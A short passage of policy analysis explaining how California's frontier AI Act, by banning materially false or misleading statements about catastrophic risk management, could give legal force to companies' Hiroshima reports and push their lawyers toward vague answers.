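California's Act may give answers in a Hiroshima report some legal force. It bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and its wording is not limited to documents the Act requires. A false statement in a Hiroshima report could therefore break the law, unless the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. This legal risk also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague answers.
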